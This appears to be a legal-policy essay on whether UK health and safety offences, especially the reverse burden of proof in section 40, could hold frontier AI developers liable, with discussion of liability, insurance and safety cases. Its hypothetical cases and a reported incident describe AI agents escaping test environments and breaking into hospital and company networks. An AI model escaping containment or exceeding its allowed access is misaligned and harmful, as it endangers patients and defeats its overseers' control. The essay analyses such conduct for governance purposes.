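On the third condition, testing a model on the developer's own computers is plainly part of its business. But HSE says that the duty-holder's control over both the conditions of the work and the place where it happens is very important, though not always decisive. A developer controls its own tests, but it has much less control over a model that a customer has built into a rota system, and almost none over weights that strangers have downloaded. Section 3 therefore fits an accident during testing better than one after release.

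The second condition can be met before anyone is hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella bacteria in its cooling towers. The prosecution did not have to prove that passers-by could have inhaled the bacteria, because a possibility of danger was enough. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a dangerous agent already exposes the public to a risk if its test environment does not fully contain it. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the agent was dangerous and that the containment was inadequate.

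The least certain point is whether the offence would apply to a developer operating abroad. The 1974 Act covers Great Britain, and ministers have extended it by order to places such as offshore installations. Courts presume that a statute does not apply to conduct abroad unless Parliament makes clear that it does. If an AI agent escaped from servers in Texas and harmed a patient in Leeds, the company would argue that it had conducted its business in Texas, the prosecutor would argue that the patient was exposed to the risk in Leeds, and the court might accept either argument.

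HSE published its position on AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE reasons that the 1974 Act applies to any technology because it sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. Employers must assess uses of AI that affect health and safety at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. In *What role does AI have in the future of health and safety?*, the law firm Foot Anstey likewise takes this to mean that AI systems used in the workplace must comply with the Act.

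Nearly all the specifics in HSE's statement concern companies that use AI at work or supply machinery containing it. One item in its list of roles is wider and covers AI wherever it affects HSE's role "to protect people and places". That could include a developer whose agent endangered the public, but HSE gives no example. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. There appears to be no reported prosecution of a general-purpose model developer under section 3.

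### An agent in a hospital

In this hypothetical case, a Manchester company with 400 employees is testing an unreleased agent on cybersecurity tasks. The agent escapes the test environment and breaks into an NHS hospital's network. While looking for passwords, it shuts down the system that stores prescriptions and allergies, and doctors work from paper for nine hours. One patient receives penicillin despite her recorded allergy and spends a week in intensive care. Two days earlier, an automatic alert had shown that the agent had reached an outside website, and the engineer on duty had let the test continue.

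HSE would first have to decide to take the case. *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, HSE's policy on when to enforce that section, gives high priority to major hazards and construction and less to most other areas. Under the policy, HSE should still consider investigating where the risk was high or the interests of justice require it. Where another regulator has an interest, the two are meant to consider which has the better powers and knows more about the risk. The Care Quality Commission regulates English hospitals but not software companies, so HSE might be the only safety regulator able to prosecute the developer.

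The prosecutor would prove from payroll records that the company was an employer, and from hospital records that the patient was not its employee. The company might argue that the break-in was not part of its business because the agent had disobeyed its instructions. That argument would probably fail, because the company was running the test itself on its own equipment. Similarly, the supermarket in *Gateway* could not avoid liability by proving that head office did not know about its manager's habit.

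The company would also describe the risk as narrowly as possible, as the chance that an agent would pick this hospital and a tired doctor would then miss an allergy. Tangerine and Veolia also tried to define their risks narrowly, but Lord Justice Hughes described them more generally. Here the risk would be that an agent able to break into computers would get out and disable a system that people's safety depended on.

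It could be harder to prove whose agent it was. An overturned dumper truck is still there for investigators to examine, but after the real breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not identify OpenAI as the source until OpenAI came forward. The prosecutor would have to make the jury sure that the agent came from Manchester, probably using the developer's own logs.

If the prosecutor succeeded, section 40 would require the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The company might argue that only a separate computing facility with no outside connection would have contained the agent, at a cost of £600,000. Suppose its expert estimates that the chance of an escape during the test was 1 in 200 and that an escape would kill two people on average. At £1.5 million a death, the value that Elliott and Appleby used, the expected cost of the deaths is 2 × £1.5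 million ÷ 200, or £15,000. The facility costs 40 times as much, which looks grossly disproportionate.

If a careful engineer who saw the alert would have raised the estimated chance of an escape to 1 in 10, the risk was then valued at £300,000. The facility costs only twice that, so the gross disproportion test might require it. Pausing testing for two days to close the gap might have cost £20,000. The company has to prove that neither step was reasonably practicable, and it is very unlikely to prove this about the pause.

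The hospital owes its patients a section 3 duty too. If its paper records left out allergies, HSE could charge both organisations, and each would have to answer for what it could have done itself. The hospital would face greater legal risk if it had bought the agent and given it access to the prescriptions system. The developer would then argue that the hospital controlled the conditions in which the agent worked, and HSE's guidance on control would support that argument.

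### When only data or money is lost

Suppose instead that the same agent never touches the prescriptions system, but copies 200,000 patient records and moves £6 million out of the hospital's bank account. The company was just as careless and the alert just as clear, but no one's health or safety was at risk. The prosecutor therefore cannot prove an essential part of the offence, and section 40 does not apply.

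A prosecutor could try to connect the loss to health by arguing that the hospital would have to cancel operations or that patients would be distressed about their records. That argument could succeed in a bad enough case, but the jury would have to be sure that the risk was real and arose from the developer's business. HSE also warns against stretching the section. Its guidance excludes unpleasant smells that harm nobody, and poor workmanship unless it has "demonstrably compromised health and safety".

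Other laws fill only part of the gap. Data protection law could lead to a fine over the records. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing. If the agent took the money without anyone intending it, the hospital could sue for its loss, but probably nobody committed a crime.

Section 3 would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the best-documented accident of this type, even if OpenAI had run the test in Britain. The published accounts describe agents breaking into a company's computers and do not suggest that anyone was in physical danger.

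Some financial losses can also endanger health. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigations were continuing. If an escaped agent stopped the department's benefit payments, claimants would first lose money, but the health of those who could not buy food or heat their homes would soon be at risk.

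### UK law in December 2026

Parliament has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator.

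The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The official *Summary of the Bill* describes the Bill as a reform of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which protect services such as electricity, water and health care from cyber-attacks. It would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 1 December, the government was still promising to pass the Bill.

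On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including the reporting of near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers then tabled a clause on AI, and commentators disagree about how far it goes. Smith reads it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). On her reading, the Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier merely because an energy company used its model.

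Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does much less. He writes that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company, HelmGuard, works on AI security, and both pieces are opinion articles. Even the power Smith describes would fall well short of a general duty to keep people safe that is backed by a criminal offence.

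In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer called for a cross-sector AI Bill to end the "wait-and-see" approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI Bill and a single regulator. The government's update to MPs a week earlier had listed no frontier AI Bill.

The business committee then asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It identified ten gaps in the law and suggested five approaches to use together, including "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". Such a duty would resemble section 3, but the committee's summary, Narayan's statement and Downing Street's announcement do not mention the burden of proof. If a Bill created the duty without specifying who bears that burden, judges would have to infer it from the wording, as the House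 of Lords did in *Nimmo*.

### What a new offence would need

A short draft makes the choices easier to see. This wording is invented and simplified.

> (1) A frontier AI developer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its development, testing and supply of AI models do not expose anyone in the United Kingdom to a risk of death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service.
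>
> (2) In proceedings for breach of this duty, the accused must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than the accused did.

The draft puts the duty on developers, whom Parliament would define by a threshold. The duty covers testing because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Whether it applies depends on where the people at risk are, which removes the argument about Texas and Leeds.

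Enforcement abroad would still be difficult. The business committee points out that companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. A British court can convict a foreign company, but collecting a fine from one with no British assets is harder. The company could also stop selling to British customers. Smith cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes this to regulatory friction, which a new offence could increase.

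Adding the loss of an essential service to the harms the offence covers would bring in the failure of a hospital or power network, without requiring proof that a particular person was in danger. Pure financial loss is harder to include, because the gross disproportion test can require a company to spend more on a precaution than the harm it is expected to prevent. That is easy to defend when lives are at risk, but there is little reason to make one company spend £2 to save another £1. A separate duty to take reasonable precautions would suit very large financial losses better.

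An offence based on "loss of control" would work poorly without a definition of the term, because a developer that could be convicted needs to know which risks are acceptable before it starts a test. The committee put undefined harms and risk thresholds first on its list of gaps, and wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

*The standard and the burden.* The draft states that the burden is legal, a point that section 40 left for the courts to settle in *Davies*. But it also copies the word "more" from section 40, so a defendant must rule out precautions that nobody has named. Parliament could narrow this by holding the developer responsible only for precautions that the prosecution named in the charge or that the developer's own staff proposed in writing. The second group would include the cheap safeguard that an engineer recommended and a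 manager rejected. Including staff proposals would also tempt managers to discourage people from writing them down, so the statute would need a duty to record safety decisions and protection for staff who report a breach. Former employees told the committee that contracts and financial pressure can discourage people in the industry from raising concerns.

Italy has chosen a narrower offence. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems. A court can more easily check a company's conduct against a list of required safeguards than decide whether it was practicable to do more. But a list can omit the precaution that would have mattered.

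*The penalty.* A fine linked to turnover, for companies only, would avoid the unresolved problem of imprisoning someone whose guilt the jury doubts.

*The regulator.* HSE has long experience of prosecuting under section 40, but AI developers are far from its priorities. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Making the institute a prosecutor would be a mistake, because developers give it access voluntarily and might stop if its findings could be used to convict them. The committee wants a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the proposed powers, which include requiring independent checks of safety claims, pausing high-risk training and testing, and suspending services. To investigate an accident,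 the regulator would also need the access that METR's investigators lacked at OpenAI, including the power to run the models involved.

### The presumption of innocence again

A court would use the factors from *Kebilene* and *Sheldrake* to assess whether the new burden is compatible with Article 6(2). This table compares section 40 with the draft offence, whose only penalty is a fine on companies.

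| Factor | Section 40 | Draft AI offence | Which is easier to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prosecution proves first | A real risk to health or safety, often obvious after an accident | A real risk of a listed harm, traced to the developer's model | Draft offence |
| Ease of proof for the defendant | Records, and usually familiar engineering | Records, and science that may be unsettled | Section 40 |
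| Danger to the public | Deaths and injuries that HSE counts every year | Possibly far greater, but mostly predicted | Arguable |
| Maximum penalty | Up to two years in prison for an individual | A fine on a company | Draft offence |
| Official reasons for a legal burden | Given after the Act had passed | Ministers can give them in advance | Draft offence, if the reasons are good |

The most serious weakness is the defendant's difficulty in proving its case. After the Manchester case, a developer could readily prove what an alert cost to investigate, but it might be unable to prove that no different training method would have kept the agent to its task, because nobody yet knows whether one would have. A court could find that burden impossible to meet on some facts. Requiring the developer to prove its case only against named precautions would reduce the problem.

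The proposed regulator would also weaken the case for the legal burden. Ministers would justify that burden partly by saying that only the developer can find out what happened. If Parliament also gave a regulator power to run the models, read every transcript and question staff, the prosecution would be much better able to prove that more was practicable. Counsel in *AH Ltd* argued that HSE's powers had made section 40 unnecessary, and this argument would be stronger against a new offence with an expert regulator. Ministers could answer that only the developer would still be able to say which safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected them. They might also limit the legal burden to cases where a developer had failed to keep the required records, which would be easier to defend.

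Judges would probably accept that Parliament may act on a public danger before a disaster happens. The Prime Minister called self-improving AI "a dangerous tipping point", and the heads of the companies have issued similar warnings. But the size of the danger alone would not satisfy a court that, in the case decided with *Sheldrake*, found that terrorism did not justify the reverse burden.

The minister in charge of a Bill must state whether they think it is compatible with Convention rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants an AI Bill, also examines government Bills for compatibility, so it would be one of the first bodies to ask why an evidential burden was not enough.

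### Proving safety before release

People who talk about putting the "burden of proof" on AI developers usually mean something other than section 40. The best-known statement of their idea is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They pointed to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies present safety cases.

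Under that proposal, a developer that fails to persuade the regulator is refused permission or has to change its plans. Nobody is convicted, so Article 6(2) would not normally apply, and the regulator can resolve its doubts in favour of safety. The official British proposals are closer to Bengio's than to section 40, because the business committee asks for independently scrutinised safety assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems. They do not include a criminal burden like section 40's, at least in their published summaries.

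Later work concentrated on what a developer could argue in a safety case, and Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments into four groups in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test but becomes unavailable as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for training, which comes before release.

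A good safety case would not necessarily be a defence under a rule like section 40. A safety case is an argument that the risk is acceptably low, while the test in section 40 is whether the company could reasonably have reduced it further. In the Manchester example, the company might have shown convincingly before the test that an escape was very unlikely, and still have no answer about the alert.

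The closest existing proposals for shifting the burden of proof after an AI accident are in civil law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused the harm, but it later withdrew the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the injured person, who must still show that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption, and pays compensation if it fails to do so.

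Parliament could combine advance approval with a section 40 offence. The 2015 offshore regulations already require operators to have a safety case accepted in advance, and section 40 applies when HSE prosecutes under them. An AI developer could likewise be required to satisfy a regulator before a dangerous test, and be prosecuted if it ignored a warning during one. The accepted safety case would be useful evidence for the developer at trial, but Parliament would have to say whether following it was a complete defence.

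## What a reverse burden can and cannot do about catastrophic AI harm

Prosecutors can use an offence like those in sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act before anyone gets hurt. Suppose that in the Manchester example a hospital technician had shut the agent out of the network before it touched the prescriptions system. HSE could still have charged the company, but would have had to prove that patients had faced a real risk. The company would then have had to explain why it ignored the alert.

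This matters most for catastrophes, because courts can do little after the worst ones. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay heavily for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

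Weil admits that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and resist awards many times larger than the loss. A British judge sentencing a company for exposing people to risk would not face those obstacles, because creating the risk is the offence. The judge would still need a credible estimate of the chance of disaster.

Section 40 would also mean the prosecution need not work out which safeguard was missing, and it would give a developer a reason to record its choices before a test. Prosecutors can also charge directors under section 37, and a director's fear of prison does not depend on how much money the company has.

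Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, since developers would then have little to fear until the catastrophe itself. An offence of exposing people to risk has a similar weakness, because prosecutors often learn of a hidden danger only when something goes wrong.

### Trials that come years later

The nursing home resident in *AH Ltd* died in 2015, and the Court of Appeal recorded that the trial was due to start on 4 October 2021. Little of that delay came from the argument about section 40. The defendants did not enter their pleas until April 2020, and the courts took two months to deal with the burden of proof, from January to March 2021.

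With a six-year delay, a trial in October 2026 would be about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. A conviction would come too late to change any decision about the model.

Weil answers that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions, however late the judgment comes. This holds for a company that plans to still exist by then. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that frontier developers plan so far ahead. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that they are racing for market share, and that start-ups may lose their investors if they don't grow as promised. Managers who think their company could fail next year have little reason to worry about a trial in 2032.

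### Harm that nobody could pay for

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if an AI system destroys the world, "it's too late to sue". Weil agreed, and said that the problem starts well short of extinction, because if a system killed a million people, neither the company nor any plausible insurance policy could cover the damages.

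No fine for a safety offence could approach the cost of a million deaths. Henderson Chambers reports that the average fine was £110,000 per conviction in 2019/20, up from £27,000 in 2014/15, and that in 2019/20 seven prosecutions ended in fines of £1 million or more. Courts fine large companies much more than the average, but Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, or roughly the average fine every 15 minutes.

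The economist Steven Shavell explained in the 1980s why a penalty that the defendant cannot pay is a poor deterrent. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a journal published in 1984, compares making people pay for harm with regulating their conduct. He thinks that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue, and the administrative costs. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he assumes that a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

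*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on care. The harm is *h*, the company's assets are *y*, and *q* is the probability that somebody sues. The formula uses the smaller of *h* and *y* because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Suppose an accident would cause £1.5 trillion of harm, the company owns £30 billion, and there is a 50% chance that somebody would sue. The company then behaves as if the accident would cost it £15 billion, 1% of the true harm. It stops spending on safety once another £1 would prevent less than £100 of expected harm, whereas society would want it to continue until another £1 prevented only £1.

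Shavell's model is about compensation, but similar arithmetic applies to fines. Section 40 makes a conviction more likely, which is like raising *q*, but it cannot raise *y*. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, doubling it does not add to the deterrent.

Trout tested how close developers are to that point by imagining a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that it would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could bankrupt many AI start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025, because he could not tell whether they would put in more money after such a bill or try to sell their shares. A $1 trillion bill would have been more than three times OpenAI's valuation.

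Trout previously argued that inability to pay was the main problem, but he later concluded that it is not. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, raising the maximum fine would change little even at companies that could afford to pay it.

Some proposals would make more money available for victims. One, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for alone. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. They estimate that five large developers could at first support cover of $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.05% of a trillion-dollar loss.

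These proposals would add little to a criminal offence, because a court cannot fine one developer for a crime that another committed, and English law generally does not let offenders insure themselves against punishment. An insurer might still insist on better precautions in return for covering the civil claims.

### When the probability is unknown

The gross disproportion test requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. HSE and the joinery trade have seen many saw accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, which is one reason Reti and Weil think ordinary insurers cannot price them.

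Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could, at worst, help somebody kill a million people. One further safeguard would cost £15 million and halve the chance of this. At £1.5 million a death, the figure Elliott and Appleby used for workplace accidents, the disaster would cost £1.5 trillion. The experts agree on all of this, but their estimates of the chance of disaster differ by a factor of a thousand.

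| Chance of disaster without the safeguard | Value of halving it | Cost of the safeguard compared with that value | Was the safeguard reasonably practicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £75 million | 0.2 times | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | £7.5 million | 2 times | Probably |
| 1 in 1 million | £750,000 | 20 times | Probably not |
| 1 in 10 million | £75,000 | 200 times | No |

Leaving out the safeguard makes the developer guilty on the highest estimate of the risk but not on the lowest. If the jurors cannot decide which expert is right, section 40 requires them to convict, even though they have not determined whether the safeguard was worth its cost.

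The developer might argue that a careful person would have settled on a figure in the middle of the table. But when estimates differ this much, the highest one dominates the average. Someone who gave the highest estimate a 10% chance of being right, and the lowest a 90% chance, would value the safeguard at about £7.6 million, and it costs only twice that. If a jury drew the line for gross disproportion at a cost of ten times the benefit, the developer would have to prove that the highest estimate had less than about a 2% chance of being right.

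This could make almost any safeguard compulsory if a prosecution witness named a high enough probability of disaster. With Weil's hypothetical 0.2% chance, for example, the safeguard would be worth £1.5 billion. But jurors can reject an estimate that has no evidence behind it, and the prosecution must first make them sure that the risk was more than fanciful. A developer whose experts put the risk at 1 in 10 million would fight hardest on that point, where the prosecution has the burden of proof.

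Weil replies to this kind of objection that every way of reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less information than juries do. A jury at least knows that a particular system failed, and how. Under section 40, the jury can treat that failure as evidence that a risk existed, but it must judge the precautions by what a careful assessor could have known beforehand.

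### Whether the law could require not building

The developer in this example could have removed the whole risk by not releasing the model. Lord Justice Asquith's test does not expressly rule that out as a precaution. On the highest estimate in the table, removing the whole risk would be worth £150 million. If the jury again drew the line at ten times that value, the developer would have to abandon the model only if doing so cost it less than £1.5 billion, and a leading model could easily be worth more.

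No court appears to have read "reasonably practicable" as requiring an employer to give up its business, and several authorities point the other way. Section 3 requires an employer "to conduct his undertaking in such a way" as to protect people, which implies that the undertaking will continue. In *Marshall v Gotham*, the Court of Appeal rejected an extreme argument, but even that argument would not have required the employer to make the mine unworkable. In *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, a 1938 House of Lords case about exposed machinery, the judges accepted that a machine could not injure anyone if nobody went near it, but employees had to reach the machine to mend it.

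In *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates* (1996), the High Court held that the 1974 Act does not determine what work people may do and is "properly concerned with the manner of its doing". The case arose after a Siberian tiger killed a keeper at Howletts, a zoo in Kent whose owner, John Aspinall, wanted his keepers to bond with the animals. Canterbury City Council used the Act to ban staff from entering the enclosures, according to The Independent.

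A prosecutor could try to distinguish the tiger case. The ban protected keepers whose job was to look after tigers, whereas the public has not taken a job with an AI developer. The prosecutor could also argue that the developer's work is building AI systems in general, so whether to release a particular model now is only a question of how it does that work. That argument would probably succeed for a pause of two days and might succeed for a delay of several months. It would be much harder to win if the only safe course was to abandon the model.

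This limit could matter most for the most dangerous systems. Weil writes that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and that no rules short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability could ensure safety. If he is right, a developer could build such a system, take every known precaution and prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. The jury would then have to acquit the developer, however dangerous the system was. To close this gap, Parliament would have to say expressly that not training or not releasing a model counts as a precaution.

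### Foreign developers and regulators who know less

Britain may be unable to enforce an offence against the company that causes the disaster, because most frontier developers have their headquarters abroad. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's criminal fines. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and failing to take a reasonably practicable precaution may not be a crime where a company director lives. Weil sees a similar problem for civil claims. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible.

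Developers that want British customers, or already have offices in London, have more to lose from a British conviction. The courts therefore have some influence over the largest American companies, but none over a developer that has no business in Britain, even if anyone can download its model.

Governments may also build or take over the most powerful systems. Weil notes that liability starts to break down if that happens, and the 1974 Act has the same gap. Its general duties bind the Crown, but section 48 exempts the Crown from the sections on offences, so nobody could prosecute a government department that trained a dangerous model.

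The regulator's lack of expertise matters less at trial than beforehand. A prosecutor who knows little about AI can still ask the developer to explain its precautions. Shavell's main reason for relying on liability is that it lets the company, which understands the risk better than the regulator, decide how much care to take. Weil adds that rules written by officials are good at spreading established practices but poor at making companies look for new ones.

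However, someone outside the company must notice the danger before there can be a trial, and section 40 does not provide the expertise needed to do that. To recognise a dangerous model, an inspector would have to know which tests to ask for and whether to believe the results.

### Powers that act before a trial

Section 40 governs how one issue is proved in a criminal trial, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Section 42 of the 1974 Act lets a court order a convicted defendant to put things right, but by then copies of the model may be all over the world. In *AH Ltd*, the Court of Appeal described inspection as the primary means of enforcing the Act, with sanctions to follow where appropriate.

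A prohibition notice takes effect much sooner, because the inspector does not have to prove an offence. The Independent reported that the council's ban at Howletts kept keepers out of the tigers' cages for 14 months, until an industrial tribunal overturned it by a majority. But the High Court's remark about the manner of doing work came in the litigation over that ban, so a developer given a notice forbidding it to train a model could rely on the remark too. The inspector would also have to find out about the training in time.

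Under a system of prior permission, the developer must apply to the regulator. If the regulator could not choose between the experts in the table, it could require the £15 million safeguard, or refuse permission until somebody had better evidence, without convicting anyone. Reti and Weil would also let regulators require catastrophe bonds as a condition of a licence. But the regulator must decide before it has seen the AI model fail, and Shavell assumes in his model that it has to set one standard for companies whose risks differ, so the standard is too strict for some and too lax for others.

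Shavell found that it is usually best to use liability and regulation together. The threat of liability makes the riskier companies do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would. But if the possible harm is so far beyond a company's means that liability barely affects its behaviour, regulation alone works just as well. On this reasoning, preventing a disaster that could kill a million people would have to depend mostly on prior permission. An offence with a reverse burden like section 40's would add more in cases like the Manchester one, where the company could pay the fine and the regulator would not have foreseen the failure when granting a permit, such as an engineer on night duty who sees an alert and lets the test run on.
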